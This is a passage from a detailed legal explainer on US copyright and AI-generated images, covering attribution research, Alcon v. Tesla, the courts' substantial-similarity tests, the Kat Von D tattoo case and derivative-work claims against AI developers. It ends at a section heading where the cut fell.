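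They trained 24 ensembles on sets of between 256 and more than 160,000 pictures, taken from seven public collections. The radius shrank as the sets grew, roughly as R ≈ c·n^(−k), where n is the number of training pictures and c and k are positive constants. They called this attribution decay. It held whether they compared pixels or meaning. It also held when they removed the same fraction of the data from each set, which rules out the explanation that the radius shrank only because each removal was a smaller share of a bigger set. They also found it in a small-scale experiment that used the slower method of training separate models, 1,282 in all.

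At large enough scales, researchers could often remove all of one artist's work from the training data without changing the output. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces an example from a model trained on public domain art by 744 artists. It shows one output surrounded by the versions the model would have made if any one of the artists had been missing.

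Dai concludes that if removing a picture changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that picture. He told Yavuz that for anyone who regards training as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Gifford thinks the finding bears on whether outputs are derivative works at all.

This is persuasive for an ordinary output but much less so for a near copy. A new picture of a lighthouse probably doesn't depend measurably on any one lighthouse picture in the data, and an artist who claims otherwise now has a harder case. But suppose fifty websites carry the same poster and all fifty files are in the training set. A model that has memorised the poster will probably still reproduce it after any one file is removed. The radius is then close to zero, even though the output is a copy. Removing everything by the artist solves this only if someone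 has identified all fifty files as hers. The test is therefore weakest for heavily duplicated pictures, where copying is most likely.

Yavuz raises a similar problem by asking whether a model could still produce something like David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if a developer removed all of Hockney's work from the training data. Dai called such scenarios speculative but thought it possible, because parodies and glimpses of the painting might remain. Yavuz suggests that a defendant could then argue that there was no infringement. That argument looks weak, because a person who copies a painting from a poster of it has copied the painting, and a model that learned *A Bigger Splash* from other people's versions has indirect access to the same expression. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives the example of a model that might make Picasso-like pictures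 with all of Picasso's work removed, but a general likeness to Picasso is mostly a matter of style, which copyright rarely protects.

Another limit is scale, since the largest set had some 160,000 pictures and commercial models train on far more. The trend suggests that a typical training picture matters even less in those models, but a trend across typical outputs is weak evidence about the unusual ones that end up in court. Gifford wants developers to adopt the method so that they can show their models' outputs do not depend on any individual's work, which would be a kind of formal guarantee against copying.

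James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that attribution, if it worked, would reliably separate copying from coincidence. He expects it to fail for the models people care about, and says courts will need other methods. For now, these are mostly the traditional ones, evidence of access to the work and similarities that suggest copying.

### Alcon v. Tesla

This uncertainty doesn't arise when a user uploads the picture, because the user chose that file and gave it to the model. The only question is whether the upload happened. *Alcon Entertainment v. Tesla*, a case before Judge George Wu in Los Angeles, centres on an alleged upload.

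On 10 October 2024 Tesla unveiled its robotaxi at a livestreamed event on a Warner Bros. studio lot. Tesla had wanted to use a still from *Blade Runner 2049* in which the character K surveys a ruined Las Vegas. Alcon, the production company that owns the film's copyright, refused all permissions, according to ABC News' *'Blade Runner 2049' producers sue Elon Musk and Tesla over AI image*. At the event Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, showed a different picture, of a figure in a long coat in a similar setting. According to Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla*, it was on screen for 11 seconds while Musk said, "I love Blade Runner, but I don't know if we want that future."

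Alcon sued on 21 October. It alleges that Tesla already had a high-resolution copy of the still and, after the refusal, had only "five hours or so" to change its plans. According to the complaint, Musk and Tesla therefore put the still, or even the whole film, into an AI image generator and asked for an image from the Las Vegas sequence, or something close to that. Alcon pleads the upload "on information and belief", meaning that it thinks this happened but does not yet have direct proof.

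In April 2025 Judge Wu allowed Alcon's direct infringement claim against Musk and Tesla to continue and encouraged the parties to settle, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright cases. In September he dismissed several claims from a later version of the complaint. Law360's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc. et al* adds that he criticised the complaint's 96 pages as evidence of a "proclivity towards overdoing things". Alcon filed a third amended complaint in October, and Musk and Tesla again asked him to dismiss it.

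In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Tentative Ruling on Motion to Dismiss Third Amended Complaint* (2026), Judge Wu refused to dismiss the claim. At this stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true and ask only whether they make a plausible claim. Judge Wu found the alleged upload plausible because of the high-resolution file, the short deadline, Musk's control of the company behind the image generator Grok, and the "general similarities" between the still and the picture at the event. He declined to consider the defendants' argument that common image generators could not accept a whole film, because it relied on information outside the complaint.

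### Copies made along the way

Musk and Tesla's second argument raises the most important issue in the case. They said that even if someone did upload the still, this was only intermediate copying, a step in making a new and different image. In their view, only the picture on the screen mattered, and it was not substantially similar to the film.

Older cases gave them some support. In *See v. Durang* (1983), John William See claimed that Christopher Durang's play *The Actor's Nightmare* drew on a draft of See's own play about an understudy forced into unfamiliar roles. The Ninth Circuit declined to look into how Durang had written his play. It compared the two plays, found too little in common beyond what the situation made inevitable, and ruled for Durang: "Copying deleted or so disguised as to be unrecognizable is not copying." This rule suits the way artists work. A painter may copy a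 photograph into her sketchbook and change it until nobody could connect the two, and few people would want a lawsuit over the sketchbook. Judge Wu himself had written in *DuMond v. Reilly* (2021), a case about two novels, that the method of copying "matters not at all".

In the Tesla ruling, Judge Wu confined that remark to cases where the plaintiff complains only about the finished work. Alcon complained both that the final picture was displayed and that the still was copied to make it. If the still was copied, all of it was reproduced, so the court would not need to ask whether the copy was similar enough. Judge Wu also pointed to *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), one of the lawsuits over AI training, as a sign that claims about intermediate copies are going ahead, and he doubted how useful older cases still were.

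He could have found support in an older case too. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a company had copied Sega's game code in order to study it and write compatible games of its own. The Ninth Circuit held that such copies could infringe even if the finished games did not. It explained that *See v. Durang* and similar decisions had dealt only with claims against final works. (Accolade still won, because the court found its copying to be fair use.)

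If other courts accept the theory, a user of image-to-image generation could be liable for uploading the artist's still even if the output resembles nothing the artist ever made, unless fair use or a licence covers the upload. She has copied the file even if she sets the strength to 1, so that the upload hardly affects the output. Similarities in mere ideas, such as a coat and a ruined city, can't show that the final picture took protected expression, but they would become useful to the artist because they can help to show that someone uploaded the protected still.

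Reason objects that the ruling will let copyright owners sue anyone they suspect of having used their work in a generator, and that the cost of defending such suits will discourage people from using the technology. The worry is fair, but the ruling is narrower than this objection implies. A district court's decision doesn't bind other judges, and Alcon had more than a suspicion. It pleaded a refused request, a file already in the defendant's hands and a five-hour deadline, and few other plaintiffs will be able to do the same.

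Judge Wu did not rule on whether the picture was substantially similar to the film, or on fair use, which he thought needed more facts. He also did not find that an upload took place. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *alcon entertainment v tesla* reports that he made the tentative ruling final after a hearing.

A month later the defendants filed their answers. Tesla (2026) denies that anyone copied the film into an image generator. It says its employees used Photoshop to make the picture from an Adobe Stock photograph, and it pleads independent creation from "a lawfully licensed stock image". Musk (2026), in *Musk's Answer and Defenses to Alcon's TAC*, denies that he created or generated the picture and says he lacks the knowledge to respond to the allegations about how others made it. His defence is that he did no copying himself, and he does not plead independent creation. Both also invoke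 the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

If Tesla is right, the case that produced a prominent ruling on AI uploads did not involve an upload. The stock photograph is in the court record, so Alcon can compare it with both the film and the picture shown at the event. Where the photograph and the event picture resemble the film in the same way, Tesla has a good explanation. Any resemblance missing from the photograph must have been added during editing, and Tesla will have to explain how. The editing files, if they survive, could settle much of this. Alcon also wants to question Musk under oath, and ChatGPT Is Eating the World reports that the two sides disagree about whether he should have to testify.

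## How American courts compare the two works

A defendant who has copied a picture may still win, because a claim over the finished image fails unless it contains enough of the earlier picture's protected expression. The Supreme Court has never said how to compare the two images, so the federal appeals courts have developed their own tests. The two most important tests for pictures are those of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states.

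Both courts struggle because people see a picture all at once, but copyright covers only part of what they see. A judge who examines a picture feature by feature may overlook the arrangement, which is often its most original part, while a juror who looks at the whole may react to a subject or style that anyone is free to use.

### The ordinary observer in New York

The Second Circuit's approach goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). Ira Arnstein, a songwriter, accused Cole Porter of taking "Begin the Beguine" and other hits from his songs. The court separated copying from what it called improper appropriation, meaning that the defendant took too much. Experts may dissect the two works to help prove copying. Whether the defendant took too much depends on how the works strike ordinary listeners, because popular songs are written for them. The court sent the case to a jury, which found for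 Porter.

Judge Learned Hand applied the same idea to a visual design in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960). A cloth maker had copied a rival's ornamental pattern for dress fabric, with some differences. Hand thought that ordinary observers would overlook the differences unless they set out to find them, and would see the same aesthetic appeal in both patterns. He took into account that the cloth was for dresses, whose buyers don't examine the fabric closely.

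An ordinary observer does not know which features of a pattern are not protected by copyright. For works that mix original and unprotected material, the Second Circuit therefore uses a "more discerning observer", who ignores the unprotected material and compares the rest. In *Folio Impressions v. Byer California* (1991), the plaintiff's fabric had roses on a background from the public domain. The court ignored the background, compared the roses and their arrangement, and found no infringement. *Boisson v. Banian* (2001) concerned alphabet quilts. Copyright does not protect the alphabet, but the designer had chosen the layout, the colours and the small pictures that filled the last row. The court found that some of the rival's quilts infringed and others did not.

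The discerning observer still has to compare the works as a whole. *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs* (1995) was about children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels. The defendant wanted the court to remove every unprotected feature and compare only what remained. The judges refused, because a painting would then have no protection if every colour in it had been used before. They compared the sweaters' "total concept and feel", a phrase from the Ninth Circuit, and found infringement.

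New York judges often compare the two works themselves, before any trial. *Peter F. Gaito Architecture v. Simone Development* (2010) confirmed that they may do so at the very start of a case, when they have the works in front of them. Loeb & Loeb's *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026) describes a recent example involving young adult fantasy novels. Lynne Freeman had sent at least ten to fifteen drafts and copies of her notes to a literary agent who also represented the author of the *Crave* series. The judge in the Southern District of New York assumed that Freeman could prove both access and similarities suggesting copying, but still ruled against her because the novels were similar only in ways common to the genre.

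An artist's claim over allegedly AI-made covers failed on the same requirement. Robert Santora, a freelance artist who had designed covers for the romance and thriller novelist Sandra Brown, sued her publisher, Hachette, alleging that it had used AI to make later covers from his. According to *Romancing the AI*, by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel, he said the new covers borrowed an overall "look and feel" that had not appeared on Brown's earlier books, including her name in a large sans-serif typeface and a cleaner, more unified design. The firm expected the claim to be difficult because copyright doesn't protect a large font or a modern look. A particular combination of layout, composition, colour and lettering could qualify, but Santora would have to show that Hachette had taken that combination and not just the conventions of romance covers.

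In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, Santora had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. One would expect this result if the typeface and the streamlined look were his best evidence. The alleged use of AI didn't help him, since copying a design trend is lawful whether a person or a program does it.

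### The Ninth Circuit's two steps

The Ninth Circuit divides the comparison into two tests, and a plaintiff must pass both. Judge Anthony Johnstone traced the tests' history in a separate opinion in that court's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a dispute over a tattoo.

The history starts with a 1970 case about greeting cards, *Roth Greeting Cards v. United Card Co.* The defendant's cards had characters similar to the plaintiff's and the same phrases, lettering and arrangement of words. The trial judge found no infringement because most of these features were free for anyone to use. The appeals court disagreed after considering the text, the artwork and how they worked together, and found that the cards were the same in "total concept and feel". Johnstone reads that phrase as an early name for the original selection and arrangement of unprotected parts.

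In 1977 the court turned this into a formal two-part test in *Sid & Marty Krofft Television v. McDonald's*. The extrinsic test compared the ideas behind two works using concrete criteria such as subject, setting and materials. The intrinsic test compared their expression by how an ordinary reasonable person would respond to it. The Kroffts had created *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show about a dragon who was mayor of a magical island. McDonald's advertised its hamburgers with Mayor McCheese, who also governed a fictional land. McDonald's pointed to differences in the characters' clothes, colours and features, but the court upheld the jury's verdict for the Kroffts because the advertisements had captured the feel of the show as a whole.

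Over the next decade judges added more criteria to the extrinsic test, including mood and theme. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the court recognised that the test now covered nearly everything about a work that could be described objectively. It redefined the two steps as an objective and a subjective comparison of expression. That left the intrinsic test, in the court's words, "virtually devoid of analysis".

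Today the two steps work like this:

1. **Extrinsic test.** The court identifies the features that the two works share and filters out whatever copyright doesn't protect. That includes ideas, facts, and stock elements that go with a subject, which lawyers call *scènes à faire*, such as waves in a picture of a storm. It then compares what is left, including any original selection and arrangement. Experts may testify. If the remaining similarity is too small, the judge can end the case before trial.
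2. **Intrinsic test.** The jury decides whether an ordinary reasonable observer would find the two works substantially similar in total concept and feel. Experts may not help with this step.

Rentmeester's claim over the Jordan photograph failed at the extrinsic test, so no jury ever compared the two photographs.

A judge can filter out too little or too much. If the judge leaves in the subject of a picture, the first person to paint two cardinals on a branch could stop others from painting the same subject. If the judge filters out every shape, colour and pose because each one is common, no picture has anything left to protect. The selection and arrangement rule is meant to prevent the second mistake, but it also makes the result hard to predict, because someone has to decide whether a group of shared features is specific enough to count as an arrangement or just describes an idea in more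 detail. The majority in *Rentmeester* thought a ballet leap towards a hoop under an open sky was still an idea.

### Thin protection

Some works contain so few creative choices that almost nothing remains after a court filters out the unprotected elements. Copyright then gives them thin protection, and only a virtually identical copy infringes.

The standard example is *Satava v. Lowry* (2003). Richard Satava made glass sculptures of brightly coloured jellyfish, each upright inside clear glass that was rounded at the top and narrower at the bottom. Christopher Lowry began making similar ones. He admitted seeing a picture of Satava's work in a magazine and examining one of the sculptures when a customer brought it to him for repair. A trial judge ordered Lowry to stop selling his sculptures.

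The Ninth Circuit reversed that order. Real jellyfish have bells and trailing tentacles, are often colourful, and often swim upright. Clear glass casings are common in glass art, and the tapering shape was standard too. The court said that copyright protects a combination of such features only if there are enough of them and their arrangement is original enough, and that Satava's combination did not meet that test. He did hold copyright in the details he had added, such as the curl of particular tendrils, the arrangement of certain hues and the shape of a particular bell. Lowry would have infringed by copying those details almost exactly.

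In *Mattel v. MGA Entertainment* (2010), a dispute over the Bratz dolls, the court said that the breadth of copyright protection depends on how many ways there are to express the idea. A painting of a red bouncy ball on a blank canvas has thin protection because there are only so many ways to paint one. There are "gazillions" of ways to make a film about an alien attack, so a particular film has broad protection and a looser copy can infringe it.

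A copyright owner can lose even when the work has broad protection. In *Rentmeester*, the Ninth Circuit said the photograph of Michael Jordan had broad protection because a photographer has an enormous range of choices when showing a basketball player in mid-air. But it ruled for Nike because Nike's photographer had made different choices.

Small changes in an AI picture can make a difference when the original has only thin copyright protection. If a user has a model rework a plain product photograph of a white mug on a white table, and the handle, shadow and angle all move a little, the new picture may contain nothing that copyright protects. The same amount of change to an imaginative painting would leave nearly all of the painter's choices in place.

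### What a photographer owns

In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company* (2005), the court usefully described where the creative choices in a photograph lie. Jonathan Mannion had photographed the basketball player Kevin Garnett for a magazine. He shot Garnett from below, against a cloudy sky, in a white T-shirt and a lot of heavy jewellery. An advertising agency used an altered version of the picture while planning a campaign for Coors Light. The finished billboard showed a different model, also against clouds in a white T-shirt and heavy jewellery, but the image was mostly black and white and the man's head was cropped out.

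Judge Lewis Kaplan distinguished three sources of originality in a photograph. The first is rendition, which is how the photographer shows the subject through choices such as angle, light and exposure. The second is timing, or being there at the right moment. Kaplan's example was Thomas Mangelsen's photograph of a salmon jumping into the mouth of a brown bear. Mangelsen's copyright protects that image, but other photographers are free to take their own pictures of a bear catching a salmon. The third is creation of the subject, when the photographer has arranged the scene in front of the camera. Copyright can then protect the scene as well as the image, because a second photographer who rebuilds the scene copies something the first one invented.

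Coors argued that the pictures shared only an idea, a young Black man in a white T-shirt and a lot of jewellery. Kaplan replied that any picture can be described generally enough to sound like an idea. He found the line between idea and expression of little use for photographs. The two images had similar poses, backgrounds, angles, lighting, clothes and jewellery, but differed in several ways. He refused to rule for either side and left the comparison to a jury.

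Under both *Mannion* and *Rentmeester*, a photographer can own a combination of choices that anyone may use individually, but the decisions differ on how soon a judge should end the case. In *Rentmeester*, Nike's photographer had also restaged a scene that someone else had arranged, but the Ninth Circuit majority didn't think a jury was needed. Judge Kaplan's approach in *Mannion* is more favorable to a photographer whose picture an AI user has restaged.

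### The Miles Davis tattoo

In 1989 Jeffrey Sedlik photographed the jazz musician Miles Davis holding a finger to his pursed lips, in dim light against a black background. Sedlik positioned Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, adjusted his hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and directed his expression.

In 2017 Katherine Von Drachenberg, a tattoo artist and television personality known as Kat Von D, offered a free tattoo of Davis to a friend who played the trumpet. The friend chose Sedlik's photograph as the reference. Von Drachenberg traced the main areas from a copy, made a stencil from the tracing and transferred it to his arm. She inked and shaded the portrait largely freehand, with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop announced on social media that the tattoo was "100% exactly the same as the reference".

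Sedlik sued, and the case went to trial in January 2024. The jurors examined the tattoo on the friend's arm. Von Drachenberg testified that she had added shading and highlights to the face and changed the waves of the hair to give a sense of movement. She had left out the black background, the clothing, part of the wrist, and Sedlik's own reflection in Davis's eyes. She admitted that the main features were "very similar" to the photograph. The jury found that the tattoo, the preparatory sketch and four social media posts were not substantially similar to it. (It excused four other posts, which showed the photograph itself, as fair use.)

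On 2 January 2026, three judges of the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict. The jury was entitled to find that the works failed the intrinsic test, and because a plaintiff must satisfy both tests, the judges did not rule on the extrinsic one. Sedlik relied on *Unicolors v. Urban Outfitters* (2017), where the court let a fabric designer win without a trial because the two designs were almost identical. Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Inks Affirmance for Kat Von D* explains that this exception didn't help him because it applies before trial, and judges who used it after a verdict would be replacing the jury's subjective view with their own.

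Two of the three judges then wrote that courts should abandon the test the panel had just applied. Judge Kim Wardlaw argued that "total concept and feel" conflicts with the Copyright Act, since section 102(b) denies protection to concepts and a feel can come from unprotected features. She pointed out that in *Feist* the Supreme Court separated the original parts of a telephone directory from the rest and did not rely on a general impression. She also worried about works in different media, because an untrained observer may miss what a tattooist has taken from a photograph, or may feel that ink on skin is never much like a print on paper.

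Her last concern also applies to AI pictures. A user can turn a photograph into a watercolour or a pencil drawing with one instruction, and the new look may distract a juror from the unchanged composition.

Johnstone focused on how unevenly the test treats the two sides. A defendant can win before trial by showing too little extrinsic similarity, but a plaintiff almost never can, because a judge may not decide the intrinsic test for the jury. The appeals court can use the extrinsic test to correct a jury that wrongly finds infringement, and it has done so several times, but a plaintiff has no remedy when a jury wrongly finds no infringement. The Ninth Circuit has never reversed a verdict of no infringement reached under the intrinsic test. Johnstone wrote that "a jury's job is to find facts, not feelings". Both judges thought the tattoo infringed.

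*Yonay v. Paramount* shows the defendant's side of this imbalance. In 1983 Ehud Yonay published "Top Guns", a magazine article about the US Navy's school for fighter pilots, and Paramount acquired the rights and made *Top Gun*. His heirs later recovered the copyright and sued over the 2022 sequel. A judge ruled for Paramount without a trial, finding that facts about a real school and real pilots were free to use, as were stock scenes such as pilots drinking in a bar. The judge also excluded the heirs' expert, who had compared the works without filtering out those facts and stock scenes. The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision, and in June 2026 Law360's *IP Notebook* listed the case among the disputes likely to go to the Supreme Court.

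Paramount won *Yonay* on the objective extrinsic test alone. That result doesn't show that filtering is unfair, because the author of an article that reports facts owns little of its content. But Sedlik could not win on that test alone, even with a much closer likeness and an admission of copying. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which side is relying on the test.

### The rehearing

Sedlik asked for a rehearing by a larger panel in February 2026. The court agreed on 9 June and vacated the January opinion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win to Face Full 9th Circuit Review* (2026), so that opinion is no longer a precedent. Legal Newsline reports that eleven judges would hear the case and that the short order gave no reasons. Sedlik's lawyers asked the panel on 29 September to abandon the intrinsic test, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright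 Test Change In Tattoo Case*. The judges had not announced a decision by early December 2026. Until they do, trial courts in the circuit must still use both tests, because the older cases that created them remain in force.

Wardlaw would prefer a replacement that focuses on separating protected from unprotected elements and drops concept and feel. Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* (2026) describes a version in which the judge first rules on which elements copyright protects, and the jury then decides only whether the defendant materially copied them. An appeals court could review the judge's ruling, and the jury would know which elements to look for.

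The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the big film studios, wants to keep the intrinsic test. Its brief in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) argues that courts in the circuit have used the test successfully for decades and that lawyers and judges know it. Although a test that favored owners would help the studios protect their own valuable copyrights, writers also sue them over films, and the intrinsic test gives the studios a second way to win those cases.

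An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tattoo Copyright Case Sparks Calls to Replace 'Similarity' Test* doubts that anyone can write an ideal replacement for the test, because there is no agreed line between substantial and insubstantial similarity. The expert seems right about the line, but that doesn't answer the complaint about appeals. A court could leave the line vague and still let judges correct a verdict that ignores what the defendant took.

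Dropping the intrinsic test would not make every court use the same method. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed says the change could bring the Ninth Circuit into line with other circuits, but New York judges also compare total concept and feel. The more important difference is that New York judges feel free to make this comparison themselves and can tell the parties which features they relied on.

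### What sways a lay observer

All these tests assume that ordinary people can judge how alike two works are without being influenced by what they know about the parties. Shyamkrishna Balganesh, Irina Manta and Tess Wilkinson-Ryan tested that assumption in *Judging Similarity* (2014). They asked lay participants how similar the two images in a pair were. They also told some participants things that should have made no difference, such as that one image was copied from the other, or how much work the first creator had put in. Those participants tended to see the same pair as more similar.

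The effect of labour on judgments of similarity is awkward for the law after *Feist*, which held that labour alone does not earn copyright protection. The effect of copying is harder to avoid, because the same jury usually hears the evidence on both copying and similarity. Jurors may still be unintentionally applying something like the inverse ratio rule that *Skidmore* ended, which required less similarity when there was stronger proof that the defendant had access to the work.

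AI cases could increase the risk that evidence of copying sways jurors' judgment of similarity. A jury might see an upload record and a saved instruction to make the artist's painting "different enough that she can't sue". Those records prove copying, but they may also lead jurors to think that two rather different pictures look alike. One remedy would be to have jurors compare the pictures before they hear about the upload.

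Nobody can predict a verdict from the experiments, because people who answer questions alone, with nothing at stake, may not behave like jurors who argue with each other for hours. The *Sedlik* jurors knew that Von Drachenberg had traced the photograph, and they still found no substantial similarity. They may have sympathised with a tattoo artist who had charged nothing, or been influenced by the differences she listed on the witness stand. Nobody can tell, because the intrinsic test doesn't require jurors to explain their decision.

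### One painting and three AI pictures

Suppose a painter named Nora Lind has made an oil painting called *The Last Ferry*. It shows a harbour at dusk, seen from a hillside above. A small ferry is leaving at the lower left, and its wake curves across the canvas in the shape of a question mark. A woman in a red raincoat stands at the stern with her back to the viewer, holding an empty birdcage. Three gulls follow the ferry. Fog covers the top third of the canvas, and one window of the ferry glows green. Lind paints in short, comma-shaped strokes, mostly in violet and ochre.

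A man uploads Lind's painting to an image model and makes three pictures. In picture A, the raincoat is blue, there are five gulls, the window glows yellow and the colours are slightly warmer. Everything else is where Lind put it. In picture B, the viewer stands on the quay, level with the deck. The woman is large and central, and faces the viewer. She still has the red raincoat and the birdcage, but the wake and the fog are gone, and there are houses behind her. Picture C is a busy market square at noon, with comma-shaped strokes in violet and ochre.

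Copying is not in dispute, so leave aside any claim over the upload itself. Filtering gives this result:

| Feature of *The Last Ferry* | Can Lind own it? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman leaving by ferry at dusk | No, an idea | Kept | Kept | Gone |
| Gulls behind a ferry | No, a stock element | Kept, with two more | Gone | Gone |
| Comma-shaped strokes, violet and ochre | Not on their own | Kept | Kept | Kept |
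| Red raincoat with empty birdcage | Only as part of a more specific combination | Cage kept, coat recoloured | Kept | Gone |
| Ferry at lower left, wake curling across the canvas | Yes, as part of the arrangement | Kept | Gone | Gone |
| Fog over the top third, with one lit window | Yes, as part of the arrangement | Kept, window recoloured | Gone | Gone |

**Picture A** very probably infringes in either circuit. Because Lind invented most of the scene, a New York judge would probably apply the ordinary observer test, and an ordinary observer would have to search for the differences. The more discerning observer test would give the same result, because even without the idea of a ferry at dusk, the two pictures share the wake, the fog, the cage and the position of everything in the scene.

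In California, picture A would easily pass the extrinsic test. *The Last Ferry* has broad protection because there are many ways to paint a woman leaving by boat, and A repeats Lind's. A jury should then find that the two pictures share the same concept and feel. Lind might even ask for judgment without a trial under the *Unicolors* exception. If the judge refused, Lind would face the same risk as Sedlik, that the jury would focus on the blue coat and return a verdict she couldn't effectively appeal.

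The small changes don't save picture A because the court measures how much of Lind's expression the man took. Two extra gulls don't remove anything of hers from the picture. Learned Hand wrote that "no plagiarist can excuse the wrong" by pointing to the parts he didn't copy, a line Johnstone quoted against the tattoo. For the same reason, no percentage of change is safe. Someone who changes 30% of the pixels but keeps the composition may have taken nearly everything that matters.

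Changes help a defendant only when they remove protected expression, as they did in Nike's photo. The man could get the same result by moving the ferry, straightening the wake, clearing the fog and redesigning the figure, but he would then have a different picture from picture A.

**Picture B** is the difficult one. Its new viewpoint removes most of Lind's arrangement, which makes it resemble the overhead view of Jordan that the *Rentmeester* court said could not infringe. But Lind invented the woman with the cage, much as Mannion arranged Garnett's clothes and jewellery. If the cage also has the same bent bars and the coat the same torn pocket, Lind has a better claim, because she can point to copied details and not just a memorable idea.

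The man would have a good chance of ending the case early in California. He would say that a woman in a red coat with an empty cage is an idea, even if it is a striking one. A judge who agreed would stop at the extrinsic test, as the majority did in *Rentmeester*. A judge who thought more like Owens, who would have let the claim over Nike's photo continue, would send it to a jury. In New York the judge could also decide the matter alone, but *Mannion* gives Lind a respectable argument that reasonable people could disagree. She would probably lose more often than she won on the facts given here, and each matching detail would improve her chances. (A picture like B also raises the issue of derivative works.)

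**Picture C** almost certainly doesn't infringe. It has a new subject, a new composition and none of Lind's figures. In New York, Lind could cite *Steinberg* to argue that style is an ingredient of expression, but the poster in that case also repeated the layout of a particular drawing. Her claim would be more like Santora's, which was about a look.

In California the judge would end the claim over C at the extrinsic test, before it reached a jury. The order matters because strokes and colours can give two paintings a very similar feel, and some jurors might well find for Lind if they applied "total concept and feel" to C without any filtering. The proposed replacement would have the same effect, since the judge would have no protected element to give the jury.

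## When an output is a derivative work and when it only shares a style

An artist who finds her picture restaged, as Lind would with picture B, will usually call the new picture a derivative work. Courts read that term more narrowly than it sounds, and artists and writers who argued that it covers anything that draws on an earlier work have lost.

### The statutory definition

Section 101 of the U.S. Copyright Act defines a derivative work as one "based upon one or more preexisting works", such as a translation, film version, art reproduction, abridgment, condensation, or "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". The definition also covers revisions, annotations and similar changes that together amount to an original work.

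The House of Representatives report on the 1976 Act explains that a work "based upon" an earlier one infringes only if it incorporates part of that work in some form. A piece of music inspired by a novel, for example, would not normally infringe. Without this limit, "based upon" could cover nearly everything, including the seascapes of a painter who has studied Turner for thirty years. In *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984), the Ninth Circuit likewise held that a work is not derivative unless its maker substantially copied the earlier one. Lisa Litchfield, who had written a musical play about aliens stranded on Earth, had argued that the film *E.T.* could be a derivative work even if it was not substantially similar to her play.

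So an artist can't win with less similarity by calling a picture derivative. Whichever term Lind uses for picture B, she has to show that the man took enough of her protected expression. The derivative work right helps her mainly against a defendant who says that his version is a different kind of thing. (It also affects what the man can own in his picture, which is a separate question.)

### A photograph turned into a sculpture

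*Rogers v. Koons* (1992) is the standard case on changing the medium. In 1980 the photographer Art Rogers took *Puppies*, a black-and-white picture of a couple on a bench with eight German shepherd puppies in their arms. A company sold it as a note card. The artist Jeff Koons bought the card, tore off the copyright notice and sent it to a workshop in Italy, where craftsmen carved the scene in wood. He told them the work "must be just like photo". Koons had the puppies painted blue, gave them bulbous noses and put flowers in the couple's hair. He sold three copies of the sculpture for a total of $367,000.

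Koons argued that he had taken only an idea. The Second Circuit agreed that anyone may depict a couple with eight puppies, but it found that the sculpture copied Rogers's composition, poses and facial expressions. The noses and flowers Koons added were too slight to matter. The judges thought the copying was so plain that no reasonable jury could disagree, so they ruled for Rogers without a trial. They also rejected Koons's argument that the sculpture was fair use because it was a parody.

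The sculpture lost part of what Rogers had created, including the light and the framing, but it infringed because it kept the arrangement of the people and animals. The same comparison works for an AI picture. A user who turns a photograph into a watercolour with an editing model may replace every surface in it and still keep the photographer's whole arrangement. But a change of medium can remove everything the artist owned. If a photographer's only creative choices were the exposure and the evening light on a public building, a sculptor who works from her picture may reproduce only the building.

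The principle also applies to shortened books. In 2017 a New York judge ruled against the makers of illustrated children's guides to novels such as *On the Road*. According to the order summarised in Justia's *Penguin Random House LLC et al v. Frederick Colting et al*, the guides reproduced the novels "albeit in a different form" and did not mainly criticise or parody them.

### The claim that every output is derivative

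In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt in California. They argued in their complaint that every output of Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work, whatever it looked like. They said that Stability AI had copied about five billion pictures from the web and that Stable Diffusion stored them in compressed form. In their view, the program had nothing else to make pictures from, so every output was based on the training pictures.

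The difficulty was that the artists had stated in their own complaint that no output was likely to be a "close match" for any particular training picture. They argued that they didn't need to show similarity because they had direct proof of copying, as Philipp explains in *Patent Poetry*. Judge William Orrick doubted this, and in October 2023 he ruled that they had to show that the outputs were substantially similar to their pictures. According to *Generating Litigation* (Jarquin, Mello and Maerker, 2024), Orrick let Andersen continue her claim that Stability AI had copied her work for training, dismissed most of the rest with permission to amend, and rejected McKernan's and Ortiz's copyright claims because they had not registered their pictures.

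A month later Judge Vince Chhabria reached the same conclusion in *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers. He ruled that the writers would have to prove that the outputs of Meta's language model LLaMA incorporated part of their books "in some form" and were substantially similar to them. The writers had argued that they did not need to show similarity, because Meta had copied their books in full to train the model. Chhabria also rejected as "nonsensical" their argument that LLaMA was itself a derivative work because it could not function without the expression extracted from their books. He saw no way to understand the model as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books.

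The judges were right about outputs, because proof that a developer copied a picture for training does little to show that a different picture made later infringes it. If every output infringed every work in the training data, a single AI picture of a lighthouse would infringe five billion works, including Andersen's comic strips.

The artists' best argument is that a painter can use their own experience as well as other people's paintings, while an image model learned how to draw from its training data. But Dai and Gifford's experiments suggest that a model can depend on a billion pictures taken together without a given output depending on any one of them.

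### Andersen since 2023

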